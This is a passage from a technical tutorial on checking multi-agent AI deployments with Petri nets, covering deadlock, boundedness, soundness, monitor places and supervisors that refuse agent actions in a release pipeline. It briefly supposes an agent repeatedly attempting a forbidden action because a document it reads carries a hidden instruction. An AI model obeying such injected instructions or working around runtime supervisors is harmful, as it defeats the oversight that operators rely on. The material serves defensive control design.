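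## Testing the net for deadlock, reachability and boundedness

It makes sense to run the faster tests first. Invariants, the state equation and siphons use only the net's arcs and initial marking, and often give an answer at once. Searching the markings can take far longer, but it settles questions the faster tests leave open. The two-agent net built earlier is small enough to illustrate each test. In it, agent A takes the repository lock (R1) and then the staging server (R2), while agent B takes them in the opposite order.

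### Invariants from the incidence matrix

The weights of an invariant form a vector x that satisfies xᵀC = 0, where C is the incidence matrix. For the two agents, C is:

| C | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
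| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| R1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| R2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

In every column, the entries for R1, A1, A2 and B2 add up to zero, and so do those for R2, A2, B1 and B2. Both sums therefore keep their initial value:

- R1 + A1 + A2 + B2 = 1
- R2 + A2 + B1 + B2 = 1

The equations used earlier to check the arcs also prove that the agents never hold the same resource at once. For example, A1 + A2 + B2 cannot exceed 1, so at most one agent has the repository lock at any time.

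Invariants can also prove that a net is bounded. Adding these two equations to A0 + A1 + A2 = 1 and B0 + B1 + B2 = 1 gives

A0 + 2·A1 + 3·A2 + B0 + 2·B1 + 3·B2 + R1 + R2 = 4.

Every place has a positive weight, so no place can hold more than four tokens, and the separate equations lower this limit to one. Gu and Zhu used the same argument for their release agent, whose net has 20 places and 18 transitions. One of its invariants covers the reviewer, the approval and every later stage of a rollout, and always totals 1, so one review cannot lead to two releases. They proved the net bounded before relying on its set of 32 reachable markings.

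A computer finds the invariants by Gaussian elimination, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the net's size. A net is bounded from any initial marking if some weighted sum of its token counts, with all weights positive, never rises. Esparza and Nielsen (2024) note in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* that linear programming can search for such weights in polynomial time. A net without them may still be bounded from the marking the designer has in mind. For example, the net in which A copies its grant to B has no such weights, but its token counts don't grow if A starts without a grant.

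Invariants cannot rule out the deadlock between A and B. Each agent has three stages, which makes nine combinations, and the invariant equations exclude the three in which both agents hold the same resource. The remaining six include A1 = B1 = 1, where each agent holds one resource and waits for the resource the other agent holds.

### The state equation as an exclusion test

The state equation M = M₀ + Cy excludes more markings than the invariants do, because y counts firings and cannot be negative. In the budget net from the first section, no invariant includes the place *budget*, so the invariants allow a marking with four calls left. The state equation excludes that marking because reaching it would require −1 calls.

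To test a forbidden marking, the designer uses a solver to look for a vector y ≥ 0 whose resulting marking has at least the forbidden number of tokens in every place. If no solution exists even when y may contain fractions, the forbidden marking is not coverable, and proving this takes polynomial time. Requiring whole numbers rules out more markings but makes the problem NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time.

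The solver can also look for deadlocks. In the two-agent net no place holds more than one token, so a transition with two input places is disabled exactly when those places hold at most one token between them. A transition with one input place is disabled when that place is empty. A deadlock must therefore satisfy:

| Transition | Condition for it to be disabled |
|---|---|
| a₁ | A0 + R1 ≤ 1 |
| a₂ | A1 + R2 ≤ 1 |
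| a₃ | A2 = 0 |
| b₁ | B0 + R2 ≤ 1 |
| b₂ | B1 + R1 ≤ 1 |
| b₃ | B2 = 0 |

With A2 = B2 = 0, the invariants give A0 = 1 − A1 and R1 = 1 − A1. The first condition becomes 2 − 2·A1 ≤ 1, which in whole numbers means A1 = 1. The condition for b₁ gives B1 = 1 in the same way. This leaves one candidate for a deadlock, found without listing any markings. If there had been no candidates, the net would have been free of deadlock.

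A candidate still needs checking, because a solution to the equation does not prove that the net can reach that marking. In the first section's example, two agents each wait for the other's message, yet the equation has a solution in which both finish. Treating that solution as proof would raise a false alarm if the marking were forbidden or, worse, give false reassurance if it were the designer's goal.

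### Siphons and traps

A siphon is a set of places such that every transition that puts a token into the set also takes one out, so once a siphon is empty, it stays empty. In the example of the two waiting agents, the mailboxes form a siphon that is empty from the start, which proves that neither agent can ever act. A trap is a set of places such that every transition that takes a token out of the set also puts one in, so a trap that holds a token will always hold one.

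In a net whose arcs all have weight 1 and whose transitions all have an input place, every deadlock comes with an empty siphon. At a deadlock, every transition has at least one empty input place. Any transition that could put a token into the set of all empty places therefore also needs a token from that set, which makes the set a siphon. If each siphon contains a trap that holds a token at the start, no siphon can ever become empty, so such a net cannot deadlock.

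The two-agent net has five minimal siphons, meaning siphons that contain no smaller one:

| Minimal siphon | Contains a trap with a token at the start |
|---|---|
| A0, A1, A2 | yes |
| B0, B1, B2 | yes |
| R1, A1, A2, B2 | yes |
| R2, A2, B1, B2 | yes |
| R1, R2, A2, B2 | no |

The first four siphons are the sets of places in the invariants. In the fifth, R1 cannot belong to a trap, because a₁ moves its token to A1, outside the set. R2 is ruled out likewise by b₁. The remaining places, A2 and B2, cannot form a trap either, because a₃ and b₃ empty them without putting a token back into either place. This siphon starts with two tokens, and once a₁ and b₁ have each removed one, it is empty and the agents are deadlocked. The designer can also see from the siphon which resources are involved, which helps with the repair.

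A failed siphon test doesn't prove that a deadlock exists, since a siphon flagged by the test may never become empty. The number of minimal siphons can also grow exponentially with the size of the net. A net that is meant to stop will fail the test because its intended end leaves a siphon empty. The designer can avoid this by adding a transition that replaces the end marking with the initial one.

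This test can miss a deadlock when arcs have weights greater than one. For example, if two readers of a read-write lock both try to become writers, they get stuck even though *lock* still holds a token.

### The full state graph

If the net is bounded, a program can list every reachable marking. It starts from M₀, fires each enabled transition, adds any marking it has not seen before, and repeats this for each new marking until none is left. For A and B, the result is:

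| Marking | Places that hold a token | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| M₀ | A0, B0, R1, R2 | a₁ to M₁, b₁ to M₂ |
| M₁ | A1, B0, R2 | a₂ to M₃, b₁ to M₄ |
| M₂ | A0, B1, R1 | a₁ to M₄, b₂ to M₅ |
| M₃ | A2, B0 | a₃ to M₀ |
| M₄ | A1, B1 | none |
| M₅ | A0, B2 | b₃ to M₀ |

There are six markings, eight firings and one deadlock, M₄. The program also gives a shortest route to the deadlock, a₁ followed by b₁. The designer can replay these two steps in the real deployment to see whether it deadlocks too.

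Once the graph is in memory, answering each of the designer's questions takes time proportional to the graph's size. A marking is coverable if some marking in the graph has at least as many tokens in every place. To check whether every run can still finish, the program searches backwards from the intended final markings and reports any marking it does not find. Checking liveness takes slightly more work. Esparza's lecture notes at the Technical University of Munich use groups of markings that can all reach one another and that no firing leaves. A bounded net is live exactly when every transition is enabled in at least one marking of each such group. In the example, the only such group is M₄ by itself, which enables nothing, so no transition is live.

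If the net passes a check on the full graph, this proves the result for every order in which the modelled events can happen. The difficulty is the number of markings to check. According to course slides from Tel Aviv University, a net with |P| places and at most k tokens per place has at most (k + 1)^|P| reachable markings. The example has eight places with at most one token each, so the limit is 256 markings, although only six occur.

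### The Karp–Miller tree for boundedness

In an unbounded net this search would never end, so it must check for growth. Suppose a run leads from a marking M to a larger marking M + L, with at least as many tokens in every place and more in some. The same firings are possible from M + L, because extra tokens never disable a transition, and repeating them leads to M + 2L, M + 3L and so on. Such a run therefore shows that the net is unbounded, and every unbounded net has one.

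Karp and Miller's algorithm uses this fact. It explores markings as before, but when a new marking is larger than an earlier one on the path that led to it, the algorithm writes ω, meaning "arbitrarily many", in each place that has gained tokens. Adding or removing tokens leaves ω unchanged. A branch ends when its marking has occurred before or enables no transition.

In the delegation net where *copy* tests A's grant and gives B another one, the algorithm starts from (1, 0), meaning one token in *A may* and none in *B may*. Firing *copy* gives (1, 1), which is larger than (1, 0), so the algorithm changes it to (1, ω). Firing *copy* from there gives (1, ω) again, so the algorithm stops. The ω shows that *B may* is unbounded.

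The algorithm always stops. By Dickson's lemma, every infinite sequence of markings contains a marking that is no larger in any place than some later one. An endless branch would therefore have to keep gaining new ωs, but a marking can have at most one ω per place.

The finished tree is enough to decide every coverability question about the net, since a marking is coverable exactly when some entry in the tree is at least as large. It is not enough to decide every reachability question, because ω replaces exact numbers. If a lead agent sends messages two at a time and nobody reads them, the mailbox always holds an even number of messages. The tree records this count as ω, which does not rule out a mailbox with exactly one message. For the same reason, the tree of an unbounded net is not always enough to determine whether the net can deadlock.

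A single coverability question can also be answered by searching backwards from the forbidden marking. For example, to check whether B can hold three grants, the search first finds (1, 2), the smallest marking from which one firing of *copy* achieves this. It then steps back to (1, 1) and to (1, 0), which is the initial marking, so the answer is yes. Esparza's notes compare this method with the coverability tree. The tree can become enormous, and the backward search has a much better guaranteed worst case, but in practice the backward search is often slower.

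### Soundness and loops that never end

The 47,000-dollar loop described earlier passed the tests for deadlock and boundedness. Soundness is the test that catches it. Wil van der Aalst introduced it for workflow nets, which model business processes. A workflow net has an initial place that no transition fills and a final place that no transition empties, and every place and transition lies on a path from the first to the second. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, define such a net as classically sound if, starting with one token in the initial place:

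- every reachable marking can still lead to the marking with one token in the final place and none elsewhere, and
- every transition can fire in at least one run.

The expensive loop fails even earlier, because no transition leads to *end* and the net therefore does not meet the definition of a workflow net. A loop can also have an exit to *end* that a single draft can never take. Suppose a draft moves back and forth between *to analyse* and *to verify*, and *publish* takes one token from each place and puts two into *end*. A single draft is never in both places at once, so *publish* can never fire and the draft circulates forever. With two drafts, the run can always finish. Blondin and colleagues use a net like this to show that soundness can depend on the number of tokens at the start, and they give another net that is sound for one token but gets stuck with two. If several runs share one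 set of places, the designer should therefore test the net with more than one starting token.

The designer can test classical soundness with the tools already described by adding a transition that moves a token from the final place back to the initial one. The original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live and bounded.

In the LangGraph workflow from the previous section, *deploy* does not wait for the owner's sign-off. One run fires *deploy* twice and leaves two tokens in *deployed*, so the net is unsound. In the extended net, one of these tokens starts a new run while the other stays behind, so tokens accumulate with each round. The boundedness test therefore detects the fault even if nobody thought to forbid a release before the sign-off.

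Agent deployments rarely have the exact form of a workflow net, because the places for locks and budgets hold tokens from the start. The designer can have the first transition produce the lock tokens and the last one consume them. Soundness then also requires every agent to return its locks. Budgets need a transition that discards unused tokens, or every run that stays under budget will violate soundness. The more general condition, that some intended end is reachable from every reachable marking, needs none of these changes.

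### How hard the questions are in general

For arbitrary nets, some of these questions are among the hardest that algorithms can answer. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory they need in the worst case. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPSPACE those that can be solved with exponential memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

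| Question | Any place/transition net | 1-bounded net | Free-choice net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | EXPSPACE-complete | true by definition | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Coverability | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Reachability | Ackermann-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial if live, bounded and always able to return to M₀ |
| Deadlock | no harder than reachability | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete if 1-bounded |
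| Liveness | as hard as reachability | PSPACE-complete | co-NP-complete, polynomial if bounded |
| Classical soundness | EXPSPACE-complete | at most PSPACE | polynomial |

Most of these entries come from Esparza and Nielsen's survey, which covers work up to the 1990s and lists the complexity of reachability as open. Richard Lipton had shown in 1976 that reachability needs at least exponential space, and Ernst Mayr had found an algorithm in 1981, but for decades nobody knew how far the true complexity lay above Lipton's bound. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (Leroux and Schmitz, 2019) gave the upper bound. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (Leroux, 2021) and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) independently proved that this bound cannot be improved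 in general.

"Ackermann-complete" refers to the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Czerwiński and Orlikowski start with F₁(n) = 2n and define each later function by applying the previous one n times, starting from 1. This makes F₂(n) = 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one before. The Ackermann function's value at n is Fₙ(n). Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

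Reachability is much harder than coverability because it can require a place to be empty at the end of a run, which coverability cannot. Transitions can't check for an empty place during the run, so both proofs rely on this final requirement instead. They add counters that track how accurately the net has simulated a machine that can test for zero. If the run gets any test wrong, a certain counter cannot reach zero by the end. The target marking is therefore reachable exactly when the net has a run that simulates every test correctly, and such a run can be astronomically long.

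Reachability has lower complexity when the number of places is fixed, but its exact complexity is still unknown. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) reports an upper bound of F_d for d counters and a best known lower bound at about half that level in the hierarchy.

A designer can avoid most of this difficulty by giving every mailbox a limit, which makes the net bounded, so that a complete search also answers the reachability questions. If the limits are all 1, the problems drop to PSPACE. Esparza's notes explain that a program can guess one firing after another while storing only the current marking, at one bit per place, and a counter that stops it after 2ⁿ − 1 steps for n places. This saves memory but not time. If an unbounded place is unavoidable, phrasing the question as coverability helps, for instance with the extra place *not yet approved*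 introduced earlier.

The soundness results are more recent. Until 2022 nobody had pinned down the cost of classical soundness. The usual test checks liveness, which is as hard as reachability. Blondin and colleagues replaced that part with a check that the extended net can always return to its initial marking, which brought the problem down to EXPSPACE. They also found that generalised soundness, where the condition has to hold for every number of starting tokens, is only PSPACE-complete. It asks for more and is nevertheless easier to decide. (With reset arcs, no algorithm can decide it, as *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) proves.)

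The polynomial entries for free-choice nets are of limited use here because nets with shared locks are usually not free-choice. In a free-choice net, a place that feeds several transitions must be the only input place of each. A workflow with branches and parallel steps but no shared resources may well satisfy this rule.

### When the state graph is too large

Each additional independent agent multiplies the number of markings. Suppose ten agents each pass through five stages in order and then stop. The state graph has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 markings joined by 78,125,000 firings, which a laptop can handle. With twenty such agents, there are about 95 trillion markings, too many for any computer to list in reasonable time.

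Most of these markings differ only in how far unrelated agents have got, and there are several ways to avoid listing them all. For the ten agents, the savings are:

| Method | What the program examines |
|---|---|
| Full state graph | 9,765,625 markings |
| Structural reduction | 1,024 markings |
| Symmetry | 1,001 markings |
| Partial-order reduction | 41 markings |
| Unfolding | 40 firings and 50 conditions |

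Structural reduction shrinks the net before the search. If each agent's four steps run in sequence and involve no other agent, it can merge them into one step. Each agent then has two stages, so ten agents have 2¹⁰ markings.

Symmetry reduction treats markings as the same if they differ only in which identical agent is in which place. Modelling ten identical agents as ten tokens in one shared chain of places uses the same idea. The five dining philosophers have 82 reachable markings, but only 18 if markings that differ only by a rotation of the table are counted as one.

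A partial-order method keeps all the places in the net but does not try every order of independent firings. Here it can run one agent at a time, each to its end, and visit only 41 markings, the initial one and one after each of the 40 steps. An unfolding is a second, acyclic net that contains each possible firing once, with the conditions it depends on, and leaves unrelated firings unordered.

Each method gives reliable answers to only some questions. The partial-order search above finds every deadlock, but it never visits a marking in which two agents are both at their third stage. If that marking is forbidden, the search has to treat the steps into and out of it as dependent, which reduces the saving. Likewise, a structural reduction must not remove a place named in the question.

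Reduction methods also save less when agents compete for resources than when they are independent. In the two-agent net, a partial-order method saves nothing. At M₀, a₁ and b₁ use different places, but a₁ takes the lock that b₂ needs once b₁ has fired, so the program has to try both orders. Symmetry reduces the six markings to four, because swapping A with B and R1 with R2 leaves the net unchanged.

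Researchers are still developing these methods. At Petri Nets 2026, the annual conference, Evangelista, Kristensen and Petrucci presented work on combining partial-order reduction with sweep-line search, which deletes markings from memory once the search has moved past them. The programme also lists a paper by Adobbati, Bernardinello and Pomello that uses a finite part of an unfolding to solve a safety game. In such a game, one side tries to keep the net out of bad markings while the other side also makes moves. A runtime faces a similar problem when events occur that it cannot refuse.

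### Tools and what they can handle

Existing tools can run these tests. TINA, a tool by Berthomieu and colleagues, builds state graphs and coverability graphs, and *PetriBench* used it to verify its benchmark answers. The best current evidence on what tools can do comes from the annual Model Checking Contest, which runs them on the same nets under the same limits. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 147 models in 1,953 versions of different sizes. The tools had 16 gigabytes of memory, up to four processor cores, and 30 or 60 minutes per run.

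Six tools took part. An examination is one kind of question, such as deadlock or liveness. The last column gives the number of answers the organisers used to rate each tool's reliability.

| Tool | Institution | Examinations entered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS-Tools | Sorbonne Université | 13 | 183,859 of 183,862 |
| TAPAAL | Aalborg University | 12 | 182,819 of 182,819 |
| SMPT | ONERA | 2 | 55,622 of 55,622 |
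| TY | Ferrite Technology | 13 | 44,894 of 45,041 |
| tedd | LAAS-CNRS | 1 | 3,849 of 3,849 |
| petrivet | Technical University of Munich | 6 | 1,821 of 1,867 |

ITS-Tools gave the most correct answers in the category that includes deadlock, liveness and 1-boundedness, and on the maximum number of tokens in a place. TAPAAL led on reachability formulas and overall, and tedd led on generating complete state spaces. TY and petrivet were new in 2026. Kordon and colleagues mention that TY's developer used generative AI to build it.

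The largest new model, a supply chain, has up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. That is thousands of times the size of Gu and Zhu's release net, but the number of places is a poor guide to how hard a net is to check. Together, the tools produced about 79% of the values required in the contest within its limits. A designer may likewise get no answer for a net with many loosely connected agents. The designer can then model fewer agents, or rely on invariants and the state equation, which don't depend on the number of markings.

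A tool's rare wrong answers matter more when a net passes than when it fails. When a tool reports a deadlock, it can usually supply the sequence of firings that leads there, which anyone can replay. A report that no deadlock exists comes with nothing as easy to check. A net that guards something important is therefore worth checking with a second tool built by a different team, which takes seconds for nets as small as the ones drawn here.

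## Changing a design that fails the tests

When a test fails, the analysis program can usually supply a firing sequence that leads to the fault. For agents A and B, the sequence is a₁, b₁, after which each agent waits for what the other holds. The designer changes the deployment so that this sequence can no longer happen, updates the net to match, and tests it again.

### Two repairs for the two-agent deadlock

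One repair is to have both agents take the resources in the same order. B now takes the repository lock first, so b₁ needs tokens from B0 and R1, and b₂ needs tokens from B1 and R2. R1 holds only one token, so once either agent has taken it, the other waits without holding anything.

The other repair leaves both orders unchanged and adds a monitor place, which exists only to enforce a counting rule. Here the rule is that only one agent at a time may hold its first resource while waiting for its second, written A1 + B1 ≤ 1. The monitor place starts with one token. Transitions a₁ and b₁ each take the token, and a₂ and b₂ each return it.

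Either way, five reachable markings remain: one in which both agents are idle, and four in which one agent is idle while the other holds one resource or both. At least one transition is enabled in each, so the deadlock is gone. The runtime has to enforce the repair too, since an instruction in B's prompt isn't enough. It must either refuse B the staging server until B has the repository lock, or keep a real counter for the monitor place and make agents wait when the counter is at zero.

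With only these two agents, neither repair removes any useful concurrency, because the only marking of the original net in which both agents held a resource was the deadlock. The choice between them matters when a third agent, C, needs one of the resources. If C needs only the repository lock, the monitor place is better, because C can work while B is using the staging server alone. Under the common order, B holds the repository lock for its whole job. If C needs only the staging server, the common order is better, because C can work while either A or B holds just the repository lock.

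With five dining philosophers, the monitor place starts with four tokens, so at most four philosophers can hold only a left fork at once. The monitor place removes one of the 82 reachable markings, the deadlock. The usual ordering repair, in which one philosopher starts with the right fork, leaves 70 reachable markings. That philosopher's first fork is also a neighbour's first fork, so the neighbour has to wait earlier than before.

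These counts leave out the overhead of running the control itself. Wang, Kelly and colleagues measured the total overhead on real programs in *Gadara* (2008). Their tool, also called Gadara, extracts a Petri net from a C program, looks for siphons that could become empty, and adds monitor places to prevent this. The modified program sometimes makes a thread wait for a lock that is free. On a small messaging server under heavy load, a version with a fixed lock order sent 94.25 megabits per second to a client machine, and the version with monitor places sent 76.88, 18% less. Under light load, response times were about the same. The loss comes partly from a coarse model. Gadara barely analyses the program's data, so it doesn't detect that the fixed order is already safe, and it adds the same control as it would to a faulty version.

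But a fixed order is harder to maintain when separate teams write parts of the software. Developers of the directory server OpenLDAP fixed a deadlock in version 2.2.21, but it returned with new code in version 2.3.13. Gadara handled this fault and two that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues measured an overhead of 3% to 10% on workloads that changed the directory, in a configuration they chose to make the overhead visible. It was negligible in a normal configuration. A fixed order therefore seems best when one team controls a few agents, and monitor places seem best when several teams keep adding agents to a deployment.

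### The general formula for a monitor place

A designer can calculate the arcs of a monitor place from the rule it should enforce. Write the rule as ℓᵀM ≤ b, where the vector ℓ gives each place a weight and b is the limit. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Feedback Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, add a place m that holds the unused part of the limit:

ℓᵀM + M(m) = b.

This sum has to be an invariant of the extended net, so every firing must change M(m) by the opposite of its effect on ℓᵀM. The new row of the incidence matrix and the initial number of tokens are therefore

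C(m) = −ℓᵀC and M₀(m) = b − ℓᵀM₀.

For the rule A1 + B1 ≤ 1, the weights are 1 for A1 and B1 and 0 for every other place. The new row is the sum of those two rows with the signs reversed:

| Row | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Monitor place | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A1 and B1 start empty, so the monitor place starts with 1 − 0 = 1 token. If the formula gives a negative number, the initial marking already breaks the rule.

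Each rule needs one monitor place, which can be calculated without listing any markings. The new place blocks a transition only when firing it would break the rule, so no other way of enforcing the rule allows more behavior. The same calculation works for rules about how many times transitions fire. For example, if deployments may not outnumber approvals, the monitor place is an approval place from which each deployment takes a token.

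The designer can get the rule from the siphon test. In the two-agent net, the places R1, R2, A2 and B2 formed a siphon that was empty at the deadlock. To keep a token in it, the designer requires R1 + R2 + A2 + B2 ≥ 1. Reversing the signs puts this into the form ℓᵀM ≤ b, and the formula then gives a monitor place with one token. a₁ and b₁ take this token, and a₃ and b₃ return it. The same five combinations of stages remain, but each agent now keeps the token until it has finished.

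A monitor place gives agents one more thing to wait for, so it can cause a new deadlock. After adding monitor places, Gadara checks for new siphons and adds more places if necessary. A budget can cause the same problem, as it did for the agent that used its three calls before submitting its work.

### Events that the runtime cannot refuse

A monitor place works only if the runtime can block the transitions that take tokens from it. Suppose B is an external test service that takes the staging server whenever the server is free. To prevent the deadlock, the monitor place would have to block b₁ after A has taken the repository lock, but the runtime cannot control b₁. *Petri Net Supervisors for DES with Uncontrollable and Unobservable Transitions* (Moody and Antsaklis, 2000) calls a rule inadmissible if a monitor place cannot enforce it directly for a reason like this.

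The standard theory for this case comes from Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown of a machine or the loss of a packet. In an agent deployment, the supervisor is the part of the runtime that refuses actions. The designer specifies which markings are forbidden and which are terminal, meaning that a run may end there. For a bounded net, a program then works out what to refuse:

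1. Start with all reachable markings and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable transition leads to a removed marking. Repeat this until there are none left to remove.
3. Remove every marking from which no terminal marking is reachable through the markings that remain.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step removes anything.

The remaining set is called a fixed point, because another round would not change it. At each marking in the set, the supervisor disables the controllable transitions that lead out of the set and allows all others. If the initial marking is no longer in the set, no supervisor can both keep this net safe and ensure that every run can still finish. Otherwise, this supervisor is the most permissive one that does both, so any other allows the same transitions or fewer. A program computes the supervisor before the agents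 start, so the runtime only has to look up the current marking in a table.

Steps 2 and 3 have to alternate because removing markings in one can leave more for the other to remove. In this example, the two-agent net's initial marking M₀ is terminal, because both agents should always be able to return to it, and no marking is forbidden. Step 3 removes the deadlock M₄. If the runtime can refuse every transition, no other marking is removed, and the five markings of the monitor place remain. If it cannot refuse b₁, step 2 removes M₁, where A holds the repository lock, because b₁ leads from there to M₄. The supervisor then has to refuse a₁, so A never gets to work.

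Four markings are left in this case, but the deployment can reach only three of them. It can't reach M₃, where A holds both resources, because the only path to M₃ went through M₁. So a designer should check both whether the restricted net is safe and what it can still do.

The common order still solves the problem here, provided A is the one to change. If A takes the staging server first, b₁ is disabled while A holds the server, and both agents can work again.

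Sometimes a stricter rule makes a monitor place usable. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through five rooms, and a supervisor must keep them from meeting by closing doors. If the supervisor could close every door, one monitor place per room would be enough, each limiting its room to one animal. But one of the cat's doors, between rooms 2 and 4 in the numbering of Yamalidou and colleagues, always stays open, so the rule must allow at most one animal in those two rooms combined. Even then, the animals can get stuck, with the mouse in room 4 and the cat in room 1, which is the mouse's only way out. To ensure that both can always get home, the rule must allow at most one animal in rooms 1, 2 and 4 combined.

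### A release agent that could not safely deploy

Gu and Zhu apply the fixed-point method to their release agent. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, and asks a human for approval. The rollout can start only when no freeze is in force, and starting it consumes the approval and a slot in the change window, a scheduled period for releases. An incident can start a freeze at any time. The forbidden markings are those in which a release has gone live during a freeze. The terminal markings are those in which the release has gone live properly, a check or the human has rejected the patch, or the agent has aborted the rollout.

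Gu and Zhu tested the full net along with four simpler versions, in which a completed rollout goes live at once:

| Version | Reachable markings | After steps 1 and 2 | At the fixed point | Reached under the supervisor | Can deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, runtime can refuse completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort and an end to the freeze | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
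| The same, but runtime cannot refuse completion | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Two phases, runtime cannot refuse completion | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

The number 20 recurs because every version has 20 markings in which the human has not approved the patch. The agent can be at any of nine stages up to the human's decision, or the run can have ended in a rejection, and each of these ten cases occurs with and without a freeze. A supervisor that limits the net to these 20 markings is safe because it blocks every approval.

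In the first version, a freeze never ends. If an incident occurs while the agent holds an approval or a rollout is under way, the run is stuck because continuing is forbidden. The incident is uncontrollable and could follow any approval, so the supervisor has to prevent all approvals. The second version adds an abort, which lets the run get past a rollout interrupted by a freeze, but an unused approval still leaves it stuck. In the third version, the freeze can end, so the agent can hold the approval until then, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two forbidden markings.

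The third version works only if the runtime can hold back the completion of a rollout during a freeze, which the real infrastructure doesn't allow. The fourth version labels completion as uncontrollable and changes nothing else. Step 2 now removes the two markings with a rollout under way, one with a freeze and one without, because an incident followed by completion leads from either of them to a forbidden marking. The supervisor must therefore refuse every rollout. An approval is then useless, so step 3 removes two more markings, which leaves 24. Four of these describe finished or aborted rollouts, which can no longer happen, so the deployment can reach only the other 20.

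If anything, this negative result understates the problem. The table treats the human's decision and the verdict on the checks as events the runtime can refuse, which is how the supervisor prevents approvals. If these events are uncontrollable too, only the six terminal markings remain. The initial marking is not among them, so no safe supervisor can ensure that the run can always finish.

The last version splits the rollout into two phases. Completion now puts the release into a staging area, and a separate *publish* transition, which the runtime can refuse, makes it live. If a freeze begins during the rollout, the release waits in staging until the freeze ends. The supervisor has to exclude only the two forbidden markings, and it can deploy. This holds even if the human's decision and the verdict on the checks are uncontrollable. But the runtime must receive notice of a freeze before it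 allows *publish*.

The optimistic label hid the fault because the third and fourth versions are the same net, with the same places, arcs and 30 reachable markings. The tests for deadlock, reachability and boundedness therefore give the same results for both. The versions differ only in which transitions the supervisor may refuse. In the third version, the supervisor kept the release safe by refusing completion during a freeze, but nothing in the real system would have obeyed that refusal.

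When it is unclear whether the runtime can refuse an event, the designer should label the event uncontrollable. If the runtime can in fact refuse it, the supervisor may restrict the agents more than necessary, but it is still safe because it doesn't rely on refusing the event. Wrongly labeling an event controllable can let an unsafe design pass the tests.

A runtime may also be able to force events instead of refusing them. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) study supervisors that can force an event to happen before any other, even an uncontrollable one. If the runtime could force an abort as soon as a freeze began, the one-phase rollout would also be safe. But the abort must take effect before the rollout completes, and the runtime must know when to force it. Tong and Cai show that a supervisor that sees only some events must make the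 same decision for all histories it can't tell apart, and that in general no single most permissive solution then exists. Splitting the rollout avoids the race between abort and completion, so it seems the safer repair wherever the infrastructure supports it.

### When a stricter supervisor causes fewer retries

A language model that receives a refusal may try again, and every attempt requires a model call. Gu and Zhu prove that the supervisor given by the fixed point does not always cause the fewest refusals overall, even though it refuses as little as possible at each marking.

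In their example, an agent can reach its goal directly or by a detour through an intermediate stage. At that stage it can either go on to the goal or attempt something forbidden. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes the detour at the start, and b the probability that it proposes the forbidden action at the intermediate stage. The most permissive supervisor allows the detour, because the intermediate stage is itself safe, and then refuses the forbidden action as often as the agent proposes it. A stricter supervisor refuses the detour. The expected numbers of model calls are:

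| Supervisor | Expected calls | With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | 1 + a/(1 − b) | 51 |
| Stricter | 1/(1 − a) | 2 |

A value of b near 1 is realistic if, for example, a document the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to attempt the forbidden action. As b approaches 1, the ratio between the two costs grows without limit. In this example, if the runtime stops every run after 20 calls, about 41% of runs fail to finish under the most permissive supervisor, and about one in a million under the stricter one.

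For the release agent, the choice is whether to require the scan before the tests. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment too early after the tests, but not after the scan. With the probabilities that Gu and Zhu assume for its other proposals, requiring the scan first reduces expected refusals if the chance of a premature request at each attempt is above 43/60, or about 72%. At 90%, premature requests add about 4.4 expected refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor, compared with 1.2 if the scan must come first. One monitor place enforces this order. It starts empty, the scan adds a token, and the tests remove it.

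These results assume that a refused agent chooses again with the same probabilities. A real model may change its plan after a refusal, repeat the same call or give up, and Gu and Zhu did not measure how often real models do each. The stricter supervisor is safe even if the assumption is wrong, because it only removes options from a supervisor that is already safe. A designer can therefore start with the most permissive supervisor, log the refusals, and forbid a harmless step if most refusals follow it and the agent can still finish another way.

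## Where agent runtimes exceed what a place/transition net captures

The release agent in the previous section had a fixed set of stages, and its designer could list every event in advance. Current runtimes start agents, change tools and merge results during a run. Extended Petri nets can describe much of this exactly, but with some extensions no algorithm can answer every question about reachability or deadlock. Other features depend on what a text means, and no kind of net can model those until someone sorts the possible texts into classes.

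### Agents created during a run

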